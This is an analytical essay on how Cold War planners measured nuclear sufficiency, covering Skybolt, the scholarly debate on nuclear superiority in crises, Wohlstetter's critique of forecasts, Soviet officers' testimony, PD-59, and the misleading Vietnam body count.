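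Edward Luttwak, a strategist writing in the same years, argued that military force has political effects in peacetime only through what other people believe about it, and that most of those people are not experts. A foreign minister or a newspaper editor will notice how many missiles each side has and how large they are, but not how accurate or reliable they are. SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze the number of missile launchers, allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054. The United States had more warheads, but on Luttwak's argument the gap in launchers could still do political harm because people saw that figure.

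Nitze and Luttwak objected more to what McNamara's analysts had counted than to counting itself. A planner who took Luttwak's advice would buy whatever impressed the right observers, which might be a big, inaccurate missile.

Observers also differ in how much convincing they need. Denis Healey, Britain's defense secretary from 1964 to 1970, said that it took only 5 percent credibility of American retaliation to deter a Soviet attack, but 95 percent to reassure the allies. If retaliation on the scale of assured destruction would kill 48 million Soviet citizens, a 5 percent chance of it is an expected loss of 2.4 million lives, more than almost any conquest could be worth. A West German given the same 5 percent figure would conclude that the Americans would probably not retaliate.

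Healey's percentages did not come from a survey or model, but he was making a point about audiences, not calculating how large a force should be. In *Healey is Wrong*, Santoro and Glosserman (2016) dispute the remark as a guide to present policy and call for more attention to deterrence itself. But his distinction between audiences is sound, because American forces had several and the Pentagon's criterion covered only the Soviet leadership.

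### Skybolt

The British government was one of those audiences, and in December 1962 McNamara's office misjudged it badly. The United States was developing Skybolt, a ballistic missile that B-52s would launch from outside the range of Soviet air defenses, and Britain planned to buy it for its own bombers. Brookings' *Skybolt Air Launched Ballistic Missile AGM-48A* describes a secret bargain between President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan, under which Britain offered the US Navy a submarine base at Holy Loch in Scotland. Britain then gave up its own long-range missile, Blue Streak.

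McNamara's case against Skybolt was, on its own terms, a careful cost-effectiveness analysis. In a December 1961 memorandum, *GAM-87A Skybolt Revised Program*, he wrote that he thought the missile was poorly suited to destroying cities, because the bombers carrying it were unlikely to survive long in a war, and to hitting urgent military targets, because it would take hours to arrive. Its remaining use was to knock out Soviet air defenses so that the bombers could get through, which Minuteman could also do from protected silos.

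McNamara then compared the cost of Skybolt with that of Minuteman. Finishing Skybolt would cost another $1,554.6 million, or $2.2 million for each of the roughly 704 missiles on alert at any time. He rightly left out the money the Air Force had already spent. An additional Minuteman cost about $4 million. Skybolt's remaining cost per missile could therefore have risen by about 80 percent before it matched Minuteman's, but he wanted it to stay "substantially less" because Minuteman was the better weapon for the job.

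By the following November, McNamara had decided to cancel Skybolt. He proposed to replace 1,012 Skybolts with 100 more Minuteman missiles and 172 more Hound Dogs, an older missile that the B-52 already carried, saving about $1.3 billion. The Joint Chiefs objected that this would substantially weaken the force, but their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, sided with McNamara. Taylor (1962), in *Recommended Fiscal Year 1964-1968 Strategic Retaliatory Forces*, called the decision "a close one". Skybolt's test failures worried him, and he expected little use for the B-52 after 1970, so a missile that arrived in 1966 or later would have only a few years to justify its cost. He also thought that the United States already had more nuclear striking power than it needed.

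Neither McNamara's memorandum nor Taylor's mentions Britain, but McNamara discussed it with Kennedy on December 10. He said he would go to London, make the "strongest possible case for the technical decision", and offer the British three other ways to meet their requirements, according to the White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962). He was treating Britain's loss as a gap in its equipment that it could fill by choosing a substitute.

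The British government saw Skybolt as the future of the country's independent nuclear force. Kennedy asked Neustadt in 1963 to investigate what had gone wrong, and Neustadt's *Report to JFK* found that Macmillan had assumed Washington would finish the missile and sell it to him. According to *The Skybolt Missile Cancellation* (1995), a Virginia Tech thesis, Macmillan's government accused the Americans of canceling the missile to force Britain out of the nuclear business, while the Americans insisted that their reasons were purely technical and financial. Hansard (1962) records that Sir A. V. Harvey, a member of Macmillan's own party, pointed out in the House of Commons on December 17 that Polaris had failed 13 times in a row at the same stage, against five failures for Skybolt. He was "highly suspicious" of American motives and said that the British were tired of being pushed around.

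When Kennedy and Macmillan met in the Bahamas two days later, Macmillan regretted that Skybolt had overshadowed the wider talks he had hoped for, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962). The Americans made offers on both Skybolt and Hound Dog, but Macmillan asked for Polaris and got it. According to another State Department record of the meeting, he agreed that Polaris was "not merely a substitute for Skybolt" but the start of a new phase in relations between the two countries.

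McNamara may still have been right to cancel the missile. His cost comparison may well have been correct, and the later sale of Polaris gave Britain a force that was easier to hide. His mistake was to treat the decision as a choice between American weapons and leave the alliance for later. His staff could have weighed the $1.3 billion saving against the likely reaction in London, just as a planner might weigh the extra cost of bombers against the ability to recall them. Kennedy could then have prepared the Polaris offer in advance instead of improvising it during a quarrel.

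### Jervis's objection

In the Skybolt affair, the British government's perceptions clearly mattered because it had based its defense plans on the missile. Nitze and Luttwak made a much broader claim, that rivals and allies everywhere are guided by the overall balance. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought this claim was mostly wrong.

Jervis made his case in a 1979 article, "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter", and in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). He started from the secure second strike, a force that can survive any attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. In his view this ability is absolute, not relative. An army twice the size of its enemy's can usually protect its country by winning, but a two-to-one advantage in nuclear weapons cannot stop the enemy from destroying its cities. Once both sides have a secure second strike, extra weapons add little,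 and the outcome of a crisis depends on which side cares more about the issue. In the formula above, *D* is enormous for both sides whatever either one buys, so the outcome depends mostly on *V*.

Jervis separately objected that the argument from perceptions can justify any force. Two arsenals can be compared by launchers, warheads, payload, megatons and other measures, and a country will nearly always be behind on one of them. If being seen to be behind is harmful, it must catch up on that measure, and then on the next. Jervis also noted that foreigners learn which measures matter partly from what American officials say. An official who announces that a gap in launchers is dangerous helps to make it so, and explaining why the gap doesn't matter would cost less than closing it.

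This is a strong argument against using perceptions to set a requirement, since nobody can say when the requirement has been met, but a weaker argument that perceptions have no effect. People could be impressed by the wrong numbers, even after Washington had told them not to be. Anyone who says a force is needed for the sake of perceptions can reasonably be asked who is looking, at which figure, and what they would do differently if it changed. Those questions could have been answered for British ministers in 1962, but they are harder to answer for Luttwak's newspaper editors, so the dispute has moved to the historical record of crises.

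### Counting crises

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argued that superiority does matter. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) accepted Schelling's picture of a contest in risk-taking but added that leaders with the larger arsenal are willing to take more risk. Their state expects to suffer less in a nuclear war (a lower *D* in the formula) because it can destroy more of the other side's weapons, so it will tend to outlast its opponent. A roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians and political scientists, describes his later book on the subject as a direct counter to Jervis.

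He tested this on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. His data have 52 rows, each of which records one state facing one opponent, which had more nuclear weapons, and whether the state achieved its basic goals. He used a statistical model to allow for other factors such as conventional military strength. The raw results, which he summarized in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013), look like this:

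| | State with more nuclear weapons | State with fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of states that achieved their goals | 53% | 15% |
| Share of the 20 crises in which at least one such state did | 55% (11 crises) | 20% (4 crises) |

If the data have one row for each side in a pair of opponents, the first line amounts to about 14 successes out of 26 for the superior side and 4 out of 26 for the inferior side. The superior side therefore succeeded about three and a half times as often. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of Kroenig's later book, puts the advantage at more than ten times. Most of the difference between these two figures must come from the model's adjustments for other factors or from changes to the data. Because the inferior side had so few successes, the adjusted figure deserves less trust than the simple table.

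A study in the same issue of *International Organization* seemed to find the opposite. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) asked whether nuclear weapons help a state compel others. Schelling had distinguished deterrent threats, which are meant to stop someone from acting, from compellent threats, which are meant to make them do something, such as hand over territory. Sechser and Fuhrmann argued that compellent threats work best when the challenger could seize what it wants by force, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both, because they destroy territory rather than capture it, and a state that used them over a minor demand would make enemies and badly damage its reputation.

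Their data covered more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, from Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats collection. They compared threats from states with and without nuclear weapons, and controlled statistically for other differences between the cases. Nuclear states did no better, and in the raw figures they did somewhat worse, succeeding about a fifth of the time compared with about a third for other states.

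These results conflict less than they appear to. Kroenig compared larger and smaller arsenals among nuclear states, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones. Kroenig also counted any serious confrontation, including those in which the superior side was only defending what it had. A large arsenal could help a state keep what it has but be useless for taking what another state has.

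### The exchange between them

Kroenig, Sechser and Fuhrmann debated the question on the political science blog Duck of Minerva in early 2013. By Kroenig's account, Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that states with nuclear superiority get their way only about half the time. He correctly replied that this rate should be compared with the 15 percent success rate of inferior states, since in many crises neither side achieves its goals.

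They also accused Kroenig of inflating his sample by counting each crisis more than once. He answered that scholars of crises normally count participants, and that the pattern survives when the 20 crises are counted instead. It does, but if historians moved three crises from the first column to the second, the lead would shrink from eleven against four to eight against seven.

The Suez crisis of 1956 shows how such a disagreement could arise. Sechser and Fuhrmann had found that Kroenig's result lost its statistical significance if each state's total included its allies' nuclear weapons. Kroenig called this unreasonable and pointed to Suez, where Britain and France attacked Egypt without telling Washington. President Eisenhower pressed them to withdraw, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made nuclear threats against London and Paris. American nuclear weapons were plainly not backing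 Britain in that crisis. But the example also weakens Kroenig's case, because Britain left at least partly under American pressure, and in a dataset that compares Soviet with British warheads, its withdrawal will count as a result of the Soviet advantage. His better answer was that the main findings held when he reran the analysis without the states that had a nuclear-armed protector.

Kroenig criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's results as strange. They had found that states with stronger conventional forces were less successful at making threats, and that threats worked better against targets that had nuclear weapons. They suggested that weak states have good reasons to resist strong ones, such as protecting their reputation. Kroenig replied that this does not explain why weak states should be better than strong ones at making threats.

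Downes and Glaser (2024) offer a possible explanation in *Compelling with the Bomb*. States decide whether to enter a crisis and whether to stay in it by judging their chances, so the opponents who remain as it escalates tend to be similarly matched in combined commitment and capability. A weak state that expects to lose gives way early, often before anyone has made a recordable threat, so the weak states left in the data are unusually determined. A comparison of recorded threats would then understate what both nuclear and conventional power can do. Both 2013 studies tried to correct for this statistically, but no correction can recover demands that governments never had to make. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, acknowledges the related difficulty that states have rarely made explicit nuclear threats in support of a demand, and that many scholars think the weapons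 work without anyone mentioning them.

Later work has not settled the argument. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev revisited the two 2013 articles and emphasized whether a state's weapons would survive an attack, which is closer to Jervis's view. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* examined who starts crises instead of who wins them. It tried several measures of the nuclear balance and also cast doubt on the idea that superiority brings political benefits.

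### Where resolve went

Both studies are about resolve, but neither measures it directly. Kroenig's theory is that more warheads give a state more resolve, which helps it win crises, but his data cover only warheads and outcomes. He also included a rough measure of each side's stakes, based on how close the crisis was to its territory, and found some evidence that stakes matter too. Distance is a reasonable measure of stakes in a border dispute but a poor one for West Berlin. Three American presidents risked nuclear war over the city, although it was deep inside Soviet-controlled territory and an ocean away from the United States.

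Sechser and Fuhrmann treated resolve mainly as a question of whether a state would lose little by carrying out its threat, which would make the threat believable. Having nuclear weapons is some evidence of what a state could do, but very little evidence of how much it wants what it is demanding. The target's resolve is even harder to observe, because it shows only when the target gives in or refuses, and by then it is too late to use it as a prediction. North Vietnam, which defied a nuclear power for a decade, would have looked weak on every variable that was easy to collect.

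In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Bell and Macdonald (2019) suspect that looking for one general effect of nuclear weapons on crises is a mistake. Studies have found no effect, a limited effect or a substantial one, and Bell and Macdonald think this disagreement is to be expected if crises work in different ways. The balance of forces matters a great deal in crises where a leader might gain by striking first, and much less in those where the danger is mostly of losing control. A scholar who pools the two kinds will get an answer that depends on which cases are in the sample.

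Even the best-documented case, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, does not show which factor decided the outcome. The United States had many times more nuclear warheads than the Soviet Union, overwhelming conventional forces in the Caribbean, and reason to worry about an island 90 miles from Florida. Nitze, who advised Kennedy during the crisis, believed nuclear superiority had been important to the outcome. McNamara and five other former officials wrote in 1982 that it had not been, because a nuclear war would already have been a catastrophe for both sides.

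## Did the calculation misread what Soviet leaders believed?

McNamara's Pentagon expected Soviet leaders to decide that nothing they could gain was worth assured destruction. It also expected them to see little reason to keep building missiles once they could do similar damage to the United States. Critics charged that both beliefs described American analysts better than the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union. Soviet missile construction soon proved the critics right about the second belief. Soviet officers interviewed as the Cold War ended gave answers closer to McNamara's view on the first.

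### Planning against an opponent

Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who became a strategist at RAND, argued that any analysis of defense has to include the opponent's choices. McNamara had given him the Defense Department's highest honor in 1965. In a 1968 essay, collected in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), Wohlstetter proposed the name "opposed-systems design" for the study of choices that another government is likely to resist. The success of a missile force depends partly on how a hostile government responds to it, whereas the storms and difficult terrain that a telephone company plans for do not change in response to its plans.

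An analyst using this method asks what the opponent could do to defeat a proposed force over the next ten or fifteen years, then redesigns the force or gives up the objective. Wohlstetter's team at RAND had worked this way. In the early 1950s it designed a system that relied on warning of an attack to protect American bombers. The team expected faster Soviet weapons to make warning inadequate by the early 1960s, so in its next study it proposed blast-resistant shelters. In the same study, it predicted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to defeat the shelters after the 1960s.

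McNamara's staff estimated how Soviet missile defenses and attacks on Minuteman would raise U.S. requirements. An American engineer could work out those moves without knowing anything about the Politburo, but predicting how many missiles Soviet leaders would want and what losses they would accept required understanding their motives.

Wohlstetter admitted that his method handled such questions badly. It worked less well the more the outcome depended on morale and training rather than technology. Before the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Egypt had about 430 combat aircraft and Israel about 200. Counting Egypt's allies, the odds against Israel looked close to four to one. Both governments had to judge by intuition what those figures meant, and Egypt's judgment was much worse. A planner could therefore follow Wohlstetter's method carefully and still misjudge what the opponent wanted.

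### The 1965 forecast

In April 1965 McNamara told *U.S. News & World Report* that the Soviets were not trying to compete in numbers. He saw "no indication" that they wanted a strategic nuclear force as large as America's. Many people in and out of government agreed, and thought the Soviet Union would settle for a couple of hundred missiles aimed at cities, roughly what it had at the time. By 1972 it had about 50 percent more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

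Wohlstetter tried to show that this was part of a pattern. In two 1974 *Foreign Policy* articles, and more fully in 1976, he compared the forecasts secretaries of defense had given Congress with what the Soviets had deployed by mid-1972. He was attacking a popular theory of the arms race, which held that the Pentagon always exaggerated the Soviet threat, built too much in response, and so provoked the Soviets to build more.

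He found 51 long-term predictions of the number of Soviet missiles and bombers, each with a high and a low figure. The low figure never exceeded the actual number, the midpoint exceeded it twice, and even the high figure reached it only nine times. In January 1964 the Pentagon's report to Congress warned against overestimating Soviet missiles, but the midpoint of its own prediction for 1967 was 120 silos too low.

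Michael Nacht, a political scientist, replied in 1975 that the forecasts had improved with time. Wohlstetter answered that this was an illusion, because most of the missiles in each new forecast were already in place when the Pentagon made it. He illustrated the point with an imaginary forecaster who expects an opponent to add 10 missiles every year, when it actually adds 100:

| Year | Forecast total | Actual total | Forecast as share of total | Forecast additions as share of actual additions |
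|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 110 | 200 | 55% | 10% |
| 5 | 410 | 500 | 82% | 10% |
| 10 | 910 | 1,000 | 91% | 10% |

The forecaster appears to improve from 10 to 91 percent without learning anything. When Wohlstetter excluded the silos that the Pentagon knew the Soviets had finished or started, the forecasts of new silos averaged about a third of the true number and got worse by about eight percentage points a year.

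Wohlstetter offered two explanations for the low forecasts, which he called speculative. The first was that American officials in the late 1950s had predicted a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor that never appeared, and their embarrassment made high estimates disreputable. Even the Air Force, whose forecasts had been far too high in the early 1960s, had joined the official consensus by late 1967. The second was that Americans believed a country needed only enough missiles to destroy some cities, and assumed the Soviets did too. Wohlstetter called the forecasts projections "in the psychoanalyst's, as well as the forecaster's sense".

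His comparison is convincing about the direction of the error, but the evidence is weaker than 51 cases might suggest. Many of the predictions covered the same years and weapons, so one wrong belief could produce dozens of wrong predictions. He also left out the missile gap by starting in 1962, though he discussed it separately and pointed out that the Pentagon had underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles in the same period. He also had an interest in the result, because he had urged the Senate in 1969 to fund a missile defense for Minuteman.

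The low forecasts of Soviet missile numbers did less harm to assured destruction than one might expect, because McNamara's staff sized the U.S. force against a worse threat than they predicted. The extra Soviet missiles also mainly endangered Minuteman, not the Polaris submarines.

### Pipes and Garthoff

Other critics made the more serious charge that the damage in McNamara's tables might not deter Soviet leaders. The best known was Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard. In 1976 the director of central intelligence asked him to lead Team B, a group of outside experts who would review secret evidence on Soviet forces in competition with the government's own analysts. The director wanted to test the complaint that official estimates were too generous to the Soviets, and he chose members known for taking "a more somber view". They concluded that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war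 "could be fought and won" and were seeking as much superiority as they could get. The exercise gave officials a strong statement of that view, but it was a poor test of whether the view was right because the members had been chosen for their pessimism.

Pipes made the argument publicly in *Commentary* in 1977. He argued that Soviet leaders believed the country with better preparations and a better strategy could win a nuclear war and survive as a functioning society, and that they did not see such a war as mutual suicide. He also argued that a country that had lost tens of millions of people to war, famine and purges since 1914 must differ from the United States in what damage it considered unacceptable.

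This directly challenged the population figure in the assured destruction criterion, and some Soviet behavior was consistent with it. Wohlstetter wrote in 1974 that the Soviet Union was spending roughly as much on defending its civilians as the United States spent on all its strategic forces, offensive and defensive. A government content to leave its cities exposed would not have spent that much. But the spending could have reflected fear of a war as well as an expectation of winning one.

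Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat and scholar who had taken part in the SALT I negotiations, disagreed with Pipes. He argued in 1982 that Soviet political and military leaders considered mutual deterrence basically stable and the best way to prevent nuclear war. He thought the political leadership had renounced superiority and that its weapons programs were mostly responses to American ones. On this reading, Soviet military writings about fighting a nuclear war described ordinary military planning for what to do if deterrence failed.

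Pipes and Garthoff could both cite Soviet texts, but neither could ask the people who had made the decisions. John Hines, a former US Army officer who analyzed the Soviet military for the government in the 1980s, recalled that much of the best secret evidence was ambiguous too. He found that both sides attacked anyone who pointed this out more fiercely than they attacked each other.

### What Soviet officers said

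Beginning in 1990, Hines interviewed retired Soviet generals, missile designers and Communist Party officials. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull published the results in a report for the Pentagon, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). Hines also used the interviews for a doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995).

The interviews contradicted Pipes's claim that the Soviets thought they could win a nuclear war. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) report in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that a Soviet defense ministry study concluded in 1968 that the country could not win even if it struck first. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on doctrine, described a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was told that an imaginary American first strike had killed 80 million Soviet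 citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry. Officers then asked Brezhnev to press a button to order retaliation. He turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked the defense minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said that the political leaders did not take part in another nuclear exercise through 1990.

Brezhnev's briefers had described the war using McNamara's two measures, deaths and lost industry. Eighty million deaths would have been about a third of the Soviet population, somewhat more than the assured destruction criterion required. Brezhnev's reaction is good evidence that damage on this scale frightened him. It doesn't show that a fifth of the population was the right threshold, since the loss of a twentieth might have frightened him just as much.

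The interviews also contradicted Garthoff on superiority. Former officials admitted that the Soviet Union had tried to get ahead of the United States, at least in numbers. They thought that the nuclear balance was unstable, because better accuracy or a larger arsenal could quickly upset it, and that the only safe position was to be ahead. Danilevich said that his country had never considered its own vulnerability desirable. Hines noted that Garthoff's view on this point came mainly from published sources and from talks with Soviet diplomats, who described deterrence in different words from the military. Danilevich also distrusted the arithmetic, saying that if war could be reduced to it, one side would announce that it had twice as many weapons and the other would surrender.

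The interviewees said that the defense industry had largely determined the size of the Soviet arsenal, an explanation that neither Pipes nor Garthoff had expected. At one point the Soviet Union was running 12 intercontinental missile programs. When some officials proposed cutting the number of missiles, industry leaders objected that workers would lose their jobs. American designs did influence Soviet technology, and the Soviets hurried to copy American missiles with several separately aimed warheads. But Hines concluded that the number of weapons depended mostly on pressures inside the Soviet Union, and that American restraint probably would not have reduced it.

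This would explain why the Pentagon's forecasts failed. Its analysts asked how many missiles a government would need to deter an attack, while Soviet factories kept producing missiles because stopping would cause trouble. Team B made a related mistake by treating the large arsenal as evidence of a plan to win a war.

One reason for caution is that army officers had an obvious motive for blaming the industrialists. One general complained that when an industrialist became defense minister in 1976, the military had been "taken over by the enemy". Some industrialists agreed with the officers about who usually won these disputes, but Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official whose office paid for the study, was not entirely persuaded. Hines also could not get useful access to Soviet military and party archives for the years after 1960, so he often relied on old men's memories of events twenty years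 earlier.

Each side misread the other. Nearly all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. They based this partly on satellite photographs that showed American missile silos close together under relatively thin covers. They reasoned that nobody would build such silos for missiles that had to survive an attack, so the missiles must be meant for a first strike. McNamara's analysts, however, had counted on many of those missiles surviving a Soviet first strike.

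### Net assessment and PD-59

Two changes in American policy were meant to correct the habit of assuming that the Soviets thought like Americans. The first was the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Marshall, a former RAND colleague of Wohlstetter's, ran from the early 1970s. Systems Analysis had looked for the cheapest way to meet a requirement, but Marshall's office compared the two sides as they actually were, including how each trained, organized, spent money and made decisions. It tried to diagnose problems and generally left others to decide what to buy. A bureaucracy that overproduces missiles is easier to recognize this way than with a model that assumes each government buys exactly what it needs.

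The other change was Presidential Directive 59, or PD-59, which President Carter signed in July 1980. His officials worried that the Soviets were building extensive shelters for their leaders and acquiring weapons for fighting a nuclear war. American intelligence believed that Soviet leaders cared most about their personal power, the structures of the Soviet state and control of Eastern Europe. The directive therefore called for plans to threaten those things selectively. Officials leaked the main points so that Moscow would learn them. Marshall told Hines that individual Politburo members were far down the target list.

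PD-59 was based more on what Soviet leaders valued than a requirement to destroy a percentage of the population was. But it also alarmed Soviet officials, who took it for a plan to kill their leaders in a surprise first strike. They became more worried a few years later, when the United States deployed missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet command posts with very little warning. The interviewees linked this fear to the German surprise attack of June 1941. An American planner might intend to destroy a bunker only in retaliation, but the same missile could destroy it at the start of a war, and the people inside could not tell which the planner intended.

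The Soviets were already preparing for such an attack. By the mid-to-late 1970s they had probably deployed special missiles that would broadcast launch orders to the rest of the force. They also worked on Dead Hand, a system that leaders could switch on in a crisis to send the orders automatically if sensors detected nuclear explosions. The interviewees disagreed about whether the automatic part ever entered service. PD-59 gave Soviet leaders another reason to want such a system, but it cannot have been the original cause because this work began years earlier.

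### More knowledge, more warheads?

Knowing more about an adversary can raise or lower the number of weapons a planner thinks necessary. PD-59 pushed the number up, because leaders' bunkers and command posts were extra targets and many were hard to destroy. The number of warheads also depends on how certain the planner wants to be of hitting each one. If each warhead has a chance *p* of reaching its target, independently of the others, then:

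chance that at least one of *n* warheads arrives = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying a bunker, two have a 75 percent chance and three have an 87.5 percent chance, so adding 100 bunkers to the target list adds 200 or 300 warheads. Such lists can be long. Burr and Savranskaya report that the first combined American war plan had 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union, and that planners averaged 85 percent assurance of delivery when the minimum was 75 percent. By comparison, 200 delivered warheads were close to enough for assured destruction in McNamara's 1964 table.

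If American officials had known about the 1968 study and seen Brezhnev at the 1972 exercise, they might reasonably have concluded that a much smaller force would deter him. If they had learned that Soviet officers inferred a first strike from the layout of American silos, they would have had a reason to change the weapons without changing their number, perhaps by relying more on submarines and less on accurate missiles near Soviet borders.

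During the Cold War, most of what officials could learn about the Soviet Union raised force requirements. Satellites could photograph bunkers and missile silos, but they could not show whether the general secretary was frightened. A planner who considers only what intelligence can observe will therefore tend to add targets, which is a version of the McNamara fallacy even when the planner is trying hard to understand the other side.

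### Payne's objection to any number

Keith Payne, an American nuclear strategist, argued that better estimates could not fix the basic method. In *How Much is Enough?*, a paper that shares its title with Enthoven and Smith's book, Payne (2010) traced the method to McNamara and objected that being able to destroy a list of targets does not guarantee deterrence. Whether a threat deters someone depends on what that person values, how much is at stake, how much risk they will take, and whether they have heard the threat and believe it. He concluded that no number of nuclear weapons can be linked predictably to successful deterrence.

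Payne thought the problem had worsened since the Cold War. The United States now had to deter several governments and some terrorist groups, many of which it understood less well than it had understood the Soviet Union. After a biological attack, it might not know who was responsible, or even that one had occurred. He therefore asked "how much do you know?" before "how much is enough?".

One obvious objection is that Congress has to fund a specific number of missiles, such as 400 or 1,000, rather than a "sufficient" number. Payne accepted that a list of targets could help guide purchases, as long as officials did not treat the result as a guarantee and kept reviewing it. But his own criteria, which included enough weapons with enough destructive power and flexibility, set no limit on how many weapons to buy. Jervis had made the same complaint about buying weapons to impress observers.

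Payne also applied his doubts unevenly. He used them against people who said that 10 to 100 surviving warheads would deter any rational leader, and he placed the burden of proof on anyone who thought nuclear weapons unnecessary for deterrence. But nobody can show that 1,000 warheads are needed if nobody can show that 100 are enough. His argument rules out certainty about any number, but it doesn't establish whether a given number is too low or too high.

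Wohlstetter's more practical advice for handling uncertainty was to make assumptions that favor the option under suspicion. If that option still loses, the analyst can reject it with some confidence, even though the model is crude. Planners can likewise test whether a force is large enough by making assumptions that count against it. McNamara estimated in 1964 that the missiles already authorized could kill about 44 percent of the Soviet population in retaliation. Even if Pipes was right that Soviet leaders would tolerate far heavier losses than Americans imagined, and deterring them required the ability to kill 40 percent of the population instead of 20, the force would still have been large enough.

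That margin protects against misjudging the amount of damage needed to deter Soviet leaders, but not against misjudging the kind. If they had cared only about keeping themselves and their party in power, threatening to kill another 50 million citizens would have done little more to deter them. A planner who suspected this would have had to learn more about the leaders before buying any weapons.

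## Why did the body count mislead in Vietnam?

Nobody could test the assured destruction calculations without fighting a nuclear war, but in Vietnam the Pentagon received new figures from the fighting every week. The best known was the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported after combat.

In most earlier wars, commanders could follow their progress by the front line on a map, but Vietnam had no front line. American troops fought the southern communists of the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese soldiers who had infiltrated the South. The United States was trying to keep South Vietnam's government in power, not to conquer North Vietnam, and on paper that government already held all the territory at stake. American troops would fight for a hill and leave it a few days later. A count of enemy dead at least gave commanders a figure that rose when they thought a battle had gone well.

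### The crossover point

General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, fought a war of attrition. He wanted to reach the crossover point, where the enemy would lose men faster than it could replace them. Its force would then shrink until its leaders negotiated or gave up.

The idea became official policy at a conference in Honolulu in February 1966. According to Vietnam War Commemoration's *1966 Honolulu Conference*, the Johnson administration set several numerical goals for the year, including protection for 60 percent of the South's population. Westmoreland argued that destroying enemy forces had to come first. One written goal was to raise enemy losses by the end of the year to the rate at which the enemy could put men into the field.

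The arithmetic is simple:

change in enemy strength = infiltration + recruitment − losses

Maxwell Taylor, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, toured South Vietnam in January 1967. His report to President Johnson (Office of the Historian, 1967) includes a forecast for the year ahead by Westmoreland's intelligence chief.

| | Men, 1967 forecast |
|---|---|
| Infiltrated from the North (7,000 a month) | +84,000 |
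| Recruited in the South (7,500 a month) | +90,000 |
| Killed, seriously wounded, captured or defected | −110,000 |
| Net change | +64,000 |

The enemy had lost about 96,000 men in 1966. The forecast was that losses would rise to 110,000 and the enemy force would still grow. Taylor thought this too gloomy. The intelligence staff assumed 1.2 seriously wounded men for each one killed, and he preferred the South Vietnamese army's own ratio of about 2.2. If deaths and serious wounds accounted for all 110,000 losses, the staff's ratio implied 50,000 dead and 60,000 wounded. At Taylor's ratio, the same 50,000 dead would mean 110,000 wounded and 160,000 losses in all. Changing the ratio could therefore add up to 50,000 losses without any change in the body count. Even with those added losses, the enemy would have gained 14,000 men.

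Officials disagreed about whether the war had already passed the crossover point, after which the enemy would lose men faster than it could add them. The Pentagon Papers' *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, part of a secret history McNamara commissioned in 1967, describes the dispute. Around the new year Robert Komer, a White House adviser, suspected that the war had passed that point. On April 27 Westmoreland told Johnson that his forces had reached it the month before, except in the two northernmost provinces. Johnson asked whether the enemy could not add divisions too.

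The enemy was in fact adding soldiers. A CIA (1967) analysis from May found that the communists' main and local forces, their full-time combat units, had grown from 85,000 men in January 1966 to more than 115,000. They grew despite American operations that the CIA described as increasingly effective. Some of the new soldiers came from village guerrilla units, so the movement as a whole had grown by less than these figures suggest.

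The enemy also had reserves it had not used. *NIE 14.3-66* (1966), a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies, put North Vietnam's training capacity at 75,000 to 100,000 replacements a year and noted that a maximum effort might double it. The top of the doubled range is 200,000 men a year, or about 3,850 a week. That is more than the enemy was losing in its worst months, even without counting southern recruits.

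### What the units reported

All these estimates of losses began with soldiers looking for bodies, often in jungle or at night. Artillery and aircraft killed people nobody on the ground saw, and the communists carried away their dead when they could. After a fight, a unit usually had to guess how many of the enemy had died, and its commander's superiors would judge him by that guess.

Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had served in Vietnam and published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Of those who replied, 61 percent said the body count was "often inflated". One called it "a fake – totally worthless". Another blamed the "incredible interest" that McNamara and Westmoreland took in the figures. After losing the war, the generals had reason to disown the measure they had used, especially if they could blame a civilian. But they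 were also admitting that officers under their command had filed false reports, which generals are reluctant to do.

Junior officers had said much the same during the war, in a 1970 Army study. They described being given quotas and sent back to recount until they met them. These accounts show why the body counts were too high, but not by how much.

The Pentagon officially counted 950,765 communist soldiers killed from 1965 to 1974, but defense officials thought this total was about 30 percent too high. Vietnam's government later reported 849,018 military dead between 1955 and 1975, about a third of them outside combat, and at least 300,000 missing. That implies roughly 570,000 combat deaths if the dead already include the missing, or roughly 870,000 if they don't. The American total would then be between a tenth and two-thirds too high.

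That error is smaller than the generals' comments might suggest, but two mistakes may have partly canceled out. Soldiers missed many enemy dead they never saw, and they counted many civilians as enemies. The marine officer Philip Caputo recalled the rule of thumb that anyone dead and Vietnamese was Viet Cong. A total that is roughly right for these reasons is a poor measure of how the war is going, and it hides many civilian deaths.

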